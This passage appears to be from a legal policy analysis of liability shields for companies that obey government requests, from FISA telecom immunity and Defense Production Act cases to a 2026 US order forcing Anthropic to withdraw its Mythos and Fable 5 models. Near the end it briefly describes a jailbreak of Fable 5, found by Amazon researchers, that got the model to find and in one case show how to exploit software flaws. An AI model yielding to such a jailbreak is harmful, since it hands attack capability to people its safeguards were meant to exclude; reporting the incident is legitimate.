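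In *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009), his later ruling on the combined cases, Walker wrote that customers usually alleged violations of the Constitution and federal surveillance law. They also brought state-law claims for breach of contract, breach of warranty, invasion of privacy and unfair business practices.

The suits were dangerous to the companies because the surveillance statutes set minimum damages. Under the wiretap law, a court may award at least $10,000 to each person whose communications a company illegally intercepted, even if the person lost no money. If a company had intercepted 20 million customers' communications, damages could reach $200 billion. The Senate Intelligence Committee estimated that the suits together sought "hundreds of billions of dollars". That estimate was a ceiling, since the customers would have had to prove the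 interception and a judge could have awarded less. A business that loses access to an AI model cannot claim comparable minimum damages.

The government asked Walker to dismiss *Hepting* under the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep secret evidence out of court and can end a case. Walker refused in July 2006 because the government and AT&T had disclosed enough that the general subject was no longer secret. He also rejected AT&T's claim to immunity, reasoning that no reasonable company could have believed that the alleged mass surveillance of domestic communications was legal. The government and AT&T appealed, but the appeals court had not ruled when Congress changed the law two years later.

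### Why the companies could not rely on existing law

The wiretap law already gave immunity to companies that helped the government under a court order or a written certification from the Attorney General or certain other officials (18 U.S.C. § 2511(2)(a)(ii)). According to a filing by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the certification must state that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the request meets all statutory requirements, and that the government requires the specified assistance. A company with either document doesn't have to determine for itself whether the surveillance is legal. Qwest had asked for documents similar to both.

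Even a company with a valid certification would have struggled to use it, because the government claimed that whether a particular company had helped was a state secret. AT&T (2006) told Rhode Island's utility regulator that the state secrets privilege belonged exclusively to the federal government, so the company could not waive it to defend itself. The Senate committee gave this as a reason for new legislation, in a passage that McKeown (2011) quotes in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp*, the appeals court's eventual decision. Walker's 2006 ruling would have let AT&T disclose whether it had a certification for intercepting the content of calls, but the government's appeal left that in doubt.

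The letters may also have fallen short of what section 2511 required. Stating that the President has authorised an activity and that the Attorney General considers it lawful is not quite the same as stating that it meets all statutory requirements, and one letter did not cite the Attorney General. The 2008 law protected companies that had certifications under section 2511, and separately protected those that had only letters of the kind the committee described, apparently because lawmakers doubted that the letters counted as certifications.

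The Electronic Frontier Foundation also argued for the plaintiffs that section 2511 barred only claims about conduct that the wiretap law authorised, so claims under the Constitution and other surveillance statutes would survive even a fully valid certification. No appeals court ruled on this argument.

### How section 802 ends a lawsuit

President Bush signed the FISA Amendments Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 110–261*, 2008) on July 10, 2008. The Act added Section 802 to FISA, barring civil suits against companies for assisting an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies one of five facts to the court.

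| Ground | What the Attorney General certifies | When the help took place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The FISA court ordered the help | Any time |
| 2 | The company had a written certification under the wiretap law, or a comparable demand for customer records | Any time |
| 3 | The company received a directive under specified surveillance statutes | Any time |
| 4 | The company received a written request or directive for the President's anti-terrorism surveillance | Under authorisations from September 11, 2001 to January 17, 2007 |
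| 5 | The company did not provide the alleged help | Any time |

Congress wrote the fourth ground for the companies that had received the letters. A letter qualifies if it came from the Attorney General, the head of an intelligence agency or the deputy of either, and stated that the President had authorised the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful. The statute does not specify who must make that determination, so the letter that relied on the White House counsel also qualifies.

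The judge must accept the certification if "substantial evidence" supports it. Liu explained that this standard is met if a reasonable person could conclude that the certified facts are true, even if the judge would conclude otherwise. Under the fourth ground, the judge mainly checks the letter and what the surveillance was for. This makes early dismissal much easier, because nobody has to decide whether the surveillance was legal or whether the company's executives honestly thought it was.

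If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the certification and its supporting documents in private, without the customers or their lawyers. The public ruling may not reveal which of the five grounds applied. Customers can submit documents and make legal arguments, but they can't see anything classified. If the court accepts the certification, it must dismiss the case "promptly". The government or the company can move a suit from state court to federal court. Section 803 prevents states from investigating or punishing a company for its alleged help.

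A company cannot start this process because only the Attorney General or the deputy can certify, and the statute does not require either to do so. Liu pointed out that a new administration might decline to certify in suits filed after it took office. A company that had fallen out with the government could therefore lose its protection when it needed it. This weakness matters to anyone who would copy the procedure for AI withdrawals.

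Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008. In the public version, he stated that every claim against the companies fell within at least one of the five grounds, and he denied that the alleged mass collection of communications had happened. He gave the details in a classified version. Because the fifth ground covers companies that gave no help, a dismissal did not reveal which companies had helped.

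The Act also protected companies for future help, but on stricter terms. Under its new section 702, the government can direct a company to assist with surveillance of foreigners abroad. The company gets immunity for complying and is paid at the prevailing rate. It can challenge the directive in the FISA court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. The Act also tightened the rules for the older certifications under the wiretap law, which must now identify the specific provision when they rely on a statute to obtain foreign intelligence. The fourth ground covers nothing authorised after January 17, 2007, so companies that acted on later informal letters do not get the protection Congress gave for the earlier ones. Section 802 was still in the U.S. Code in January 2026, under the title *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses*.

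### The constitutional challenge

Walker dismissed the customers' suits against the companies on June 3, 2009. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld section 802 on December 29, 2011, in an opinion by Judge Margaret McKeown. The court considered only whether the law was constitutional, because the customers did not ask it to decide whether the evidence supported Mukasey's certification.

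Several of the customers' arguments concerned the separation of powers. Only Congress can change a statute, and in 1998 the Supreme Court had struck down a law that let the President cancel individual spending items after signing them. The customers argued that section 802 gave the Attorney General a similar power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later told the Supreme Court that the old surveillance law governed a lawsuit if the Attorney General did nothing, but a different rule governed it if he filed a certification. McKeown had answered that Congress wrote both rules and the Attorney General only triggered a defence. Other statutes work the same way. For example, the Attorney General can certify that a federal employee was acting within the scope of the job, which makes the government the defendant in place of the employee.

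The customers came closest to winning on the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to provide an "intelligible principle" when delegating power to officials. Section 802 specifies what the Attorney General may certify but gives no guidance on when to do so. Walker ordered extra briefs on the issue and called it "a close question". He upheld the law because its subject was narrow, it concerned national security, and the Senate report made Congress's purpose clear. McKeown found the question easier, concluding that the five grounds limited the Attorney General's discretion well enough.

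The customers also argued that Congress had told judges how to decide pending cases. The Supreme Court had refused to apply such a law in *United States v. Klein*, a dispute over property seized during the Civil War. Walker replied that Congress may change the law that governs a pending case, and had done so by creating a new immunity. A judge could still reject a certification that lacked evidence.

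The customers argued that Mukasey's role and the secret evidence violated the Due Process Clause, which guarantees fair legal procedures. Mukasey had publicly called immunity "a fair and just result" before he certified the facts that triggered it. McKeown held that he had not acted as a judge, since a court reviewed what he certified, and that officials may have opinions about legislation they later carry out. She also rejected the objection to secrecy because the customers knew the five possible grounds for immunity and could argue against each. The court assumed, without deciding, that the clause protects a pending lawsuit as property.

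Both courts also relied on the fact that Congress had left suits against the government untouched, so customers could still ask a judge to rule on the surveillance. On October 9, 2012, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That ended the suits against the companies without endorsing the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, which does not bind federal courts in other regions.

The decisions suggest that Congress could also bar customers' contract claims against an AI developer, even after a withdrawal. The telephone customers' breach of contract claims ended with their other claims because section 802 applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and, unlike the 2015 Act, does not preserve existing contracts. But both courts gave weight to the secrecy of intelligence work and the President's authority over national security. A court might scrutinize more closely a law that cancelled ordinary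 commercial debts after a public shutdown.

### Was the rescue justified?

Supporters of immunity mainly argued that companies would stop cooperating without it. The Senate committee warned that the private sector "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests" and called the resulting loss of intelligence unacceptable. Michael Kellogg, who represented the companies on appeal, said they faced "ruinous liability" without the law, according to Courthouse News.

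The companies also had a claim to fair treatment. After an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, officials assured them in writing that the surveillance was lawful, and the government then prevented them from producing those assurances in court. This argument does not depend on predicting future cooperation. It is weaker for a company that had lawyers experienced in surveillance law and could have insisted on the documents that section 2511 required.

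Opponents replied that Congress had created the damages to make companies refuse illegal requests. The telephone company is often the only outsider who can object to secret surveillance, because the people under surveillance don't know about it. Senator Russ Feingold, in a speech quoted by Liu, said immunity would set "a terrible precedent" by giving companies a "get out of jail free" card. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the appeals court that the law let the executive grant "civil pardons". The law also removed much of the legal advantage Qwest had gained by refusing, because the companies that agreed would now pay no damages.

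Congress considered several compromises. Under one bill, the government would have replaced the companies as defendant in suits that met certain criteria. Customers would have kept their claims, and taxpayers would have paid any damages. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the bill by 13 votes to 5, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). In July 2008 the Senate turned down three amendments to the final bill. Arlen Specter's amendment would have required the court to decide whether the surveillance was constitutional before dismissing a case. Sheldon Whitehouse's would have protected only companies that had reasonably believed in good faith that they were acting lawfully. Jeff Bingaman's would have delayed certifications until 90 days after government inspectors reported on the programme.

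Opponents also warned that customers would be left without a remedy, and later events largely proved them right. In 2010 Walker found the government liable for wiretapping an Islamic charity without a warrant, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the damages award in 2012 because Congress had not waived the government's immunity. A suit by the Center for Constitutional Rights failed because the plaintiffs could not show that the surveillance had affected them. Carolyn Jewel, one of the original *Hepting* plaintiffs, sued the NSA in September 2008, and almost thirteen years later the Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for the government in *Carolyn Jewel v. NSA* (2021). The courts had described suits against the government as the customers' alternative, but secrecy and the government's legal protections made those suits nearly impossible to win.

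### Cooperation with and without immunity

Events in February 2008 briefly tested the supporters' prediction. The Protect America Act, a temporary surveillance law that gave companies immunity for obeying new directives, expired while the House and Senate disagreed over immunity for past conduct. On February 22, Mukasey and the director of national intelligence, Michael McConnell, told Congress that some companies had reduced their cooperation and that the government had lost intelligence as a result. By the next day, they said the companies were cooperating again, although with misgivings, and might stop if the uncertainty continued.

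The episode is some evidence that legal uncertainty can slow companies down, and that the delay can be short. It is weaker evidence about retroactive immunity, because the companies were worried about whether the expired law would protect new work, and the officials describing the problem were then lobbying for the bill.

Yahoo's response to the same temporary law shows that immunity does not guarantee compliance. In 2007 the company received directives to help with surveillance. It had immunity if it obeyed, but it refused, arguing that the directives violated its users' constitutional rights. A liability shield could not resolve this objection, because Yahoo was disputing the government's right to the information. The FISA court ordered Yahoo to comply in 2008, and the government sought fines of $250,000 a day if it did not. Yahoo complied and lost its appeal.

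Telephone companies agreed to the NSA's requests in 2001, almost seven years before Congress enacted retroactive immunity. Qwest is the only large telephone company publicly known to have refused the requests. The lack of special protection evidently did not prevent widespread compliance, even though federal law imposed heavy damages for illegal surveillance.

AI developers might behave differently from the telephone companies, which had reason to expect that customers would never find out. Customers notice within minutes when a developer withdraws a model, so its lawyers would have to plan for claims immediately. The telephone companies also had written assurances and a plausible claim to immunity under existing law, whereas a developer would have only the record of a telephone call. However, the developer's contracts limit what most business customers can recover, while the telephone companies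 faced damages that could have bankrupted them.

Qwest's refusal is also poor evidence that companies need a promise of later protection. Its lawyers reportedly said the company would have been much more comfortable with a court order or a letter from the Attorney General's office, and the government could have sought either in 2001. Congress instead protected the other companies afterwards, through the 2008 Act, which was signed two years and five months after *Hepting* was filed. The case did not end until more than four years after the signing.

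## Protection for obeying emergency orders and requests in defence, banking and communications

Congress took years to protect the telephone companies, but some legal protections are already in place when an emergency begins. The law has protected defence suppliers since 1950 and, since 2021, banks that keep a suspicious account open when the police ask. It also protects communications companies that hand over customer data when someone's life is in danger, and vaccine makers in public health emergencies. These rules are a closer parallel to a model withdrawal than the 2015 Act is, because each protects a company that breaks a duty it would normally owe to someone.

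### Section 707 and the late airliners

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (section 4557 in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title) protects companies that obey orders under the Act. Nobody can be held liable for "damages or penalties" over an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Like section 708, this protection is exempt from the Act's expiry date.

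On a strict reading, a supplier that agreed to an informal request would have no protection, because it had received no "order". The leading case on that question is the Fifth Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976). Between 1965 and 1968, Douglas Aircraft agreed to supply Eastern with nearly 100 jets for about half a billion dollars. Ninety arrived late, by a total of 7,426 days, an average of roughly 80 days each. Eastern sued in 1970 and won a judgment of $24.5 million, including interest, against McDonnell Douglas, the company formed when Douglas merged with McDonnell in 1967.

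McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War for its late airliner deliveries. Under the government's rating system, factories had to fill higher-rated orders first, and airliners had the same rating as most military aircraft. If two orders with equal ratings conflicted, the Defense Department could apply for a higher rating, which took weeks. By the end of 1965 it had so many urgent orders that it asked for airliners to lose their rating. The aviation industry objected and the department backed down, but in return it insisted that manufacturers informally put particular military orders first. In a July 1966 letter, the director of the Office of Emergency Planning called this arrangement a "voluntary agreement" and asked the Secretary of Commerce to issue formal directives wherever they were needed to guarantee military deliveries.

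Officials told individual companies that a directive would follow if they resisted an informal request. Pratt & Whitney, which supplied all of Douglas's engines, complied so that the government would not remove the airliners' rating, according to one of its executives. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that his company put military spare parts ahead of Douglas's orders even though Douglas was the more valuable customer. In a 1968 telegram explaining its delays, another landing-gear company said of the industry's promise to put military work first, "We have no choice but to adhere to it."

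The trial judge considered all of this voluntary. The jury heard that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay, and the judge kept out evidence of informal pressure on Douglas's suppliers. The jurors then found none of the 7,426 days of delay excusable.

Two of the Fifth Circuit's reasons for reversing the judgment concerned the informal requests. Eastern's contracts excused delays caused by "any act of government" or by "governmental priorities", and the court held that the informal policy qualified. It also held that section 707 would have protected the company even without that clause. Congress had not defined "order" in the Act, and courts had long read the word in earlier wartime statutes to include demands that officials phrased as polite requests. In a First World War case, the test was whether officials had made the manufacturer understand that it had "no option to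 decline". The court also noted that, at the 1950 hearings on the Act, the Secretary of Commerce had promised to try voluntary methods first and keep the compulsory powers in reserve as a "big stick".

The judges also had practical reasons for reading the section broadly. On Eastern's reading, a supplier would have been protected if it obeyed a formal order that later turned out to be illegal, but liable if it met an informal demand that the government could lawfully enforce. The standard contract defences could create the same anomaly for an AI developer. Suppliers would also have learned to insist on perfect paperwork before acting, even when the military needed them to act quickly. The court quoted a 1921 New York decision that held that a "laggard who feared the financial results" under his civilian contracts deserved no encouragement.

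Even so, McDonnell Douglas won only a new trial. Eastern blamed bad management at Douglas, so a second jury would have to decide how much of the delay the policy had caused. It would also have to decide whether Eastern had told McDonnell Douglas in time that it considered the late deliveries a breach. Eastern's position was awkward because it had told its shareholders, the public and, under oath, the federal government that war priorities were holding up its planes. But by the time of the appeal, McDonnell Douglas had been through almost three years of pretrial disputes and a trial of four and a half months. Section 707 has no procedure for early dismissal, so when the facts are in dispute it works much like an affirmative defence.

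### Whether the *Eastern* ruling would cover a withdrawal

The official's evening telephone call to an AI developer is no more informal than the requests in *Eastern*, so the lack of paperwork would not by itself defeat a section 707 defence. In 1966 officials could have issued a directive under the Defense Production Act, and the aviation companies knew it. The court stressed this repeatedly and protected the companies because the requests were coercive in substance. The developer would therefore also have to show that the official could have compelled the withdrawal under the same Act, which is the harder question. If the government's only real threat was an export-control order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, section 707 would not apply, because that order would come from a different statute.

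The contract half of the ruling may be more useful to a developer, because it does not depend on the Defense Production Act. The Fifth Circuit drew on a long line of cases in which courts excused companies that gave in to official pressure before it became a formal command. In *The Kronprinzessin Cecilie* (1917), for example, the Supreme Court excused the owner of a German liner that turned back to port shortly before the First World War began, because the owner did not have to wait for the declaration of war. A developer that switched off its model because it reasonably expected an export-control order could cite these cases, but they would be little help to one with no reason to expect an order.

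In *Eastern*, the Fifth Circuit also held that if a force majeure clause lists a particular event as an excuse, the event counts even if both sides could have foreseen it. General wording about causes beyond the seller's control usually covers only events that were unforeseeable when the parties signed. California law governed the airline's contracts, and Anthropic and OpenAI also choose it for their American customers. OpenAI's clause lists "governmental action", while Anthropic's has only the general wording. Few customers would have foreseen an emergency withdrawal before June 2026, but almost anyone in the industry could foresee one now. On this reasoning, Anthropic's clause gives it less protection under contracts it has signed since then. However, California judges don't have to follow a federal court's reading of their state's law, and *Eastern* concerned goods rather than a hosted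 service.

### Agent Orange and the cost of settling

If section 707 applies, it protects a company from having to pay damages. It does not reimburse a company that has paid to settle a lawsuit, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). During the 1960s, Hercules and the Wm. T. Thompson Company made Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam to destroy crops and the enemy's hiding places. The military prescribed the formula and told the manufacturers to identify the drums' contents only with an orange band. Under the Defense Production Act, the government required Thompson to produce the herbicide or face civil and criminal fines.

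Veterans who believed that the herbicide had made them ill began suing the manufacturers in the late 1970s. In May 1984, hours before the trial was due to start, the manufacturers agreed to pay $180 million. Hercules's share was about $18.8 million and Thompson's about $3.1 million. The two companies had also spent more than $9 million between them on their defence, and they asked the government to pay them back.

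The Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to two. Thompson argued that when the government forces a company to make a dangerous product to government specifications, it implicitly promises to cover the company's losses. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that section 707 "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". The Court thought a contracting officer was unlikely to have made such an unlimited promise, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bans officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress had also passed detailed statutes that let officials indemnify certain contractors, for example against nuclear accidents. Those statutes would have been unnecessary if courts could infer a promise from the circumstances.

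Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented, arguing that the companies should have had a chance to prove that the government had accepted the risk. The companies alleged that officials knew the herbicide was unsafe and kept this from them, so they could not have bargained for a higher price to cover lawsuits. When the companies appealed to fairness, the majority replied that the injured veterans could not recover from the government either.

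The manufacturers would probably have won if they had not settled. Nearly 300 plaintiffs stayed out of the settlement and lost, partly because the courts accepted that a contractor is not liable for following military specifications. But that defence was still uncertain in 1984. One judge had ruled for the manufacturers on it, the judge who took over the case had withdrawn the ruling, and the Supreme Court did not endorse the defence until 1988. A company that can't be sure such a defence will succeed may reasonably pay to end a lawsuit, but after *Hercules* it can't expect the government to reimburse it unless an official with legal authority to do so promised this in advance.

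The case also left the reach of section 707 uncertain. The government argued that the section protects a company only against customers whose orders were delayed or displaced because government orders took priority. The appeals court had read it in much the same way, but the Supreme Court found no need to decide the point. *Eastern* does not settle it either, because the airline was such a customer, waiting for planes while the factories worked on military orders.

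The narrow reading would leave an AI developer open to lawsuits after withdrawing a model. The billing company from the earlier example could still sue, because no government order would have been filled ahead of its own. A hospital patient harmed while the model was off could also sue, because the patient was never a customer. Under the literal wording, both claims would fail if the developer had acted on an order under the Act. Until a court decides which reading is correct, a developer's lawyers could not safely advise that section 707 bars either claim.

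### Keeping a suspicious bank account open

Banking law shields companies that comply with certain requests they are free to refuse. Detectives investigating a money launderer often want the suspect's account to stay open so they can see where the money goes. A bank that has noticed suspicious payments would usually rather close the account, because regulators can penalise banks that let criminals move money through them.

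Congress dealt with this problem in January 2021. The U.S. Code's *Safe harbor with respect to keep open directives* protects a bank from liability under the main federal laws against money laundering for keeping an account open at a law enforcement agency's written request. Federal and state agencies also may not take adverse supervisory action under those laws solely because the bank agreed. Despite the word "directives", the bank is free to refuse, as the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the banking regulators jointly confirmed that month. FinCEN (2021) added that regulators should not criticise a bank solely for keeping the account open at the agency's request, or for deciding to close it.

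Asking a bank to keep a suspect's account open takes little paperwork. Suppose the Federal Bureau of Investigation wants to make such a request on Monday, March 2. It first notifies FinCEN, then sends the bank a written request that ends on August 31. By Wednesday, the bureau must give FinCEN a copy and report whether the bank has agreed. A local police force would need FinCEN's concurrence before sending a request. The process involves no judge and requires no proof that the suspect committed a crime.

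FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007), guidance that predates the statute, says that a supervisory agent or a government lawyer should issue the letter, which should state its purpose and last no more than six months. The agency can send another when it expires. FinCEN also recommends that the bank keep the letter for at least five years after it expires. The bank can then use it to prove who asked for its help and what they wanted. The telephone companies could not do that in *Hepting*, because the government treated its requests as state secrets.

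The protection covers only what the bank does to maintain the account between the date of the request and its end date. If the bank in the example is still running the account on September 1 without a new letter, the protection no longer applies. While the request is in effect, the bank must keep monitoring the account and reporting suspicious transactions. Regulators may check with the agency that the request is genuine.

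The most serious limit is that the statute protects the bank only from liability "under this subchapter", the part of the U.S. Code that contains those money-laundering rules. A parallel provision in the U.S. Code's title on banks is limited in the same way. Neither mentions lawsuits by people whom the account holder has cheated, and those suits can be expensive. Mintz's *When Banks Face Ponzi Scheme Liability* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a case against Columbia, a bank, over a fraud on investors. Columbia allegedly knew how the money was moving, processed thousands of transactions and kept the accounts open. The court refused to dismiss claims that Columbia had aided the fraud, partly because the bank's own risk ratings and reviews of its customers suggested that it knew what was happening.

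That case apparently involved no keep-open request, but a request could make a bank's position worse. The plaintiffs have to prove that the bank knew about the fraud, and a letter from the police about a suspicious account is good evidence that it did. The bank would answer that it kept the account open to help an investigation, and a jury might well agree, but section 5333 would not stop the case from reaching a jury.

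An AI developer would be in the opposite position from the bank, because the government would be asking it to stop a service and its own customers would be the most likely to sue. A shield copied word for word from section 5333 would protect the developer from regulators but not from those customers.

### Emergency disclosure of customer data

Communications companies have much better protection against private lawsuits. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids telephone, email and internet companies to volunteer their customers' messages and records to the government. Section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it to disclose the data without delay. Congress did not prescribe a form for the government's request, and the company can disclose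 the data without any request because the exception depends on what the company believes. It can also refuse a request without penalty under the Act.

Section 2707 lets a customer claim at least $1,000 from a company that wrongly disclosed their data, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful. Two provisions protect a company that disclosed data in a real emergency, or in what it honestly believed was one. Section 2703(e) bars suits against a provider for giving information in accordance with a "statutory authorization", which should include the emergency exception. Section 2707(e) makes good-faith reliance on such an authorisation a "complete defense" to any civil or criminal action under the Act "or any other law". That phrase is broad enough to cover a claim that the company broke the privacy promises in its contract, whereas the 2015 Act on cybersecurity information would preserve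 such a claim.

A good-faith defence can lead to a long argument about what the company's employees were thinking, but a form certifying the emergency can shorten it. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless* (2017), the appeals court that had decided *Eastern* upheld the dismissal of a customer's suit over phone records that Verizon had given the police. An officer had certified on Verizon's emergency form that the request involved danger of death or serious injury. The court held that Verizon was entitled to rely on the form, so the case ended without a trial.

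Companies agree to most emergency requests. Apple reported 1,162 worldwide in the second half of 2020 and provided data in response to 93 per cent. Meta reported about 21,700 in the first half of 2021 and provided at least some data for 77 per cent. Some of the roughly 5,000 other requests were probably for data that Meta did not have, so not all were refusals. The totals also include requests from foreign governments, to which American law applies differently. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023.

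These figures show that companies with a strong shield still refuse some requests. They don't show how many requests the companies would grant without the shield, because it applied throughout. Granting a data request also costs a company very little, whereas a developer that withdraws a popular model loses revenue every hour.

Legal permission and a liability shield don't guarantee that a company will respond quickly either. In June 2007 a kidnapper took Kelsey Smith, an 18-year-old, from a shop's car park in Kansas. Verizon took about four days to give the police the location of her mobile phone, though the emergency exception allowed it to do so on the first day. Once the police had the location, searchers found her body within about an hour. Kansas legislators later concluded that a voluntary system was too slow when a life was at stake, and they passed a law requiring telephone companies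 to provide location data in such emergencies. Many other states copied the law for the same reason.

Companies have good reason to hesitate, because some emergency requests are fake. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and telephone numbers to hackers who posed as law enforcement officers. The hackers had broken into real police email accounts, so their messages appeared to come from the police. A shield that covers good-faith mistakes protects a company deceived in this way, but the customers whose details it disclosed may have nobody to sue except the hackers.

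An AI developer could face the same trick. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service might pose as a Commerce Department official to persuade it to switch off a model that thousands of businesses use. If the liability shield depended only on good faith, the developer would have less reason to call the department back and check that the request was real.

Section 2702 might already protect a developer that discloses user data in an emergency. If someone is using its model to plan an attack on a power station and people could die, the developer could give investigators the attacker's prompts and account details, provided it counts as a communications or remote computing service under the Act. That seems likely for a service that stores customers' conversations, though courts have barely considered the question. The defence would not cover a decision to switch the model off for everyone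 else.

### The PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) gives companies the broadest immunity. It applies once the Secretary of Health and Human Services publishes a declaration that a disease or other health threat is an emergency or may become one. The declaration specifies the products it covers, such as vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. Companies that make or distribute those products, and the people who administer them, are then "immune from suit and liability" under federal and state law for losses related to the products' use. A company does not need an individual request to be protected.

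The Act defines loss to include death, injury, property damage and "business interruption loss". The main exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Plaintiffs must bring those claims in the federal court in Washington, D.C., and prove them by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

In exchange, Congress set up a compensation fund for people whom the products seriously injure and for the families of those who die. The fund can pay medical bills, part of a victim's lost income and a death benefit. Applicants generally have one year from the date they received the product to file a claim. They must show that the product caused the injury, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

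By June 2024 the fund had received more than 13,000 claims related to Covid-19 and had decided only about a quarter of them, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It had found very few of the claims it had decided eligible. A compensation fund makes broad immunity easier to defend only if it has the staff and legal criteria it needs to pay people.

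The PREP Act's fund would also fail to cover most losses from an AI withdrawal, which would mostly be refunds and lost sales. The Act bars claims for business interruption, but the fund pays only for physical injury and death, so a company that loses business gets nothing. The other three rules provide no fund, and the loss usually stays with whoever suffered it.

| Rule | Trigger | Form of request | Claims barred | Who bears the loss |
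|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 707 | Compliance with a rule, regulation or order under the Defense Production Act | Formal order or, under *Eastern*, an informal demand backed by power to compel | Damages and penalties, though courts may limit this to claims by customers whose orders the government displaced | The customer, or the company if it settles |
| Keep-open requests | A law enforcement request to keep a bank account open, after notice to FinCEN or with its concurrence | Written, with an end date | Liability and supervisory action under money-laundering law, but no private fraud claims | Fraud victims, or the bank if they sue and win |
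| Emergency disclosure | The company's good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | Any form, or none | Civil and criminal claims under any law | The customer whose data the company disclosed |
| PREP Act | A declaration by the Secretary of Health and Human Services | Published declaration | Almost all claims for loss, except for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct | The person harmed, with federal compensation for some serious injuries and deaths |

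## How AI developers responded to US government requests in 2026

In 2026, AI developers responded to US government interventions without a liability shield comparable to those for defence suppliers or vaccine makers. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, a few weeks after the company had granted a smaller request. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model. In the autumn, it reportedly asked both companies to pause research that might help to break encryption.

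### The telephone company that lost access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for the general public. It first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could look for flaws in their own software, and then to about 40 more. Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company then added about 50 others, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

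One addition was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications firm, apparently the same one, and that the company had quickly done so. Some news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

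This is the closest known example of a developer withdrawing a deployed model because officials asked. Any fear of a lawsuit evidently did not delay Anthropic for long. But the account comes from one anonymous source with a reason to make the company look cooperative, and the request affected only one customer. A firm suspected of links to China would also have been reluctant to draw attention to itself by suing.

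### The telephone call and the order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use, on June 9. It released Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that other developers' models were also a concern.

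| Date and Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials call Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| June 12, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic has disabled both models for everyone |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech sues the government |
| June 26 | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
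| June 30 | The department lifts the order for both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The more detailed news reports attach the 90-minute deadline to the first telephone call, not to the order. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, which relays an Axios report, puts that call at 1 p.m., so the deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the order arrived. The order itself allowed no such period, because its licence requirement applied immediately. Other reports can give the impression that the 90 minutes were a deadline for obeying the order. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes "to comply".

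For more than four hours, Anthropic faced a situation close to the hypothetical evening call. Officials wanted it to withdraw a model that customers were using, but it had no written order and kept the model running. The two sides disagree about whether it refused. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has said it did, and an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the models "but was unsuccessful". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that officials gave no details on the first call and that the company never refused to fix a problem.

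Accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic responded promptly. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. In a June 18 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether officials had first requested a voluntary pause and how long they had waited before issuing the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

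Anthropic and the government both describe a dispute over evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also says that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. A source told Axios that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Officials replied that the jailbreak gave access to the dangerous capabilities Anthropic had promised to block. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, partly supports both sides. It says the jailbroken model mostly identified security flaws but in one case showed how to exploit one.

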